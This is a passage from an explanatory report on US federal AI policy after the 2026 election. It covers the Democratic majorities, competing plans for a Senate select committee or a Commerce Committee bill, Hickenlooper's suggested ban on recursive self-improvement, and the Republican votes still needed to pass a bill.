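Several things weakened the bargain in 2026. State frontier laws were already in force or on the way, so the mild federal duties in the June draft would have added little to what large developers had to do. The summer's hacking incidents then led many Democrats to ask for more than safety plans and reports. Lieu said in June that the commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year". That expectation would have given Democrats a sensible reason to wait, though it is an inference that it made them less willing to compromise.

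### The position after the 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, and will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily. The poll combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills and had no opinion on testing frontier models. Stan reported that voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

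The Democrats have not settled who will write their AI bill. In the Senate, that would normally be the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell is in line to chair. In October she released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people to sue AI developers.

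Other Democrats want a new panel. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed one again on November 19, in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader. Both senators had sponsored bills for voluntary testing in the 118th Congress. In his letter, Hickenlooper now asked for "clear rules of the road" and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). None of the main bills of 2024 or 2025 would have banned that.

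Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Democratic senators elected Schumer on December 1 (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*). In the House, Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee before the election.

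A select committee could give AI more attention than Commerce, which also handles subjects such as aviation and shipping. But the Senate would first have to create it, staff it and decide whether it could send bills to the floor. Commerce would still write the law if the new committee could only hold hearings, and Cantwell would have reason to resist losing AI to a committee that could write bills. Senate Democrats wanted to move quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), and using Commerce would probably be faster.

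With their new majority, Democrats no longer have to get a bill past a reluctant Republican chair or Speaker, but they still need at least four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.
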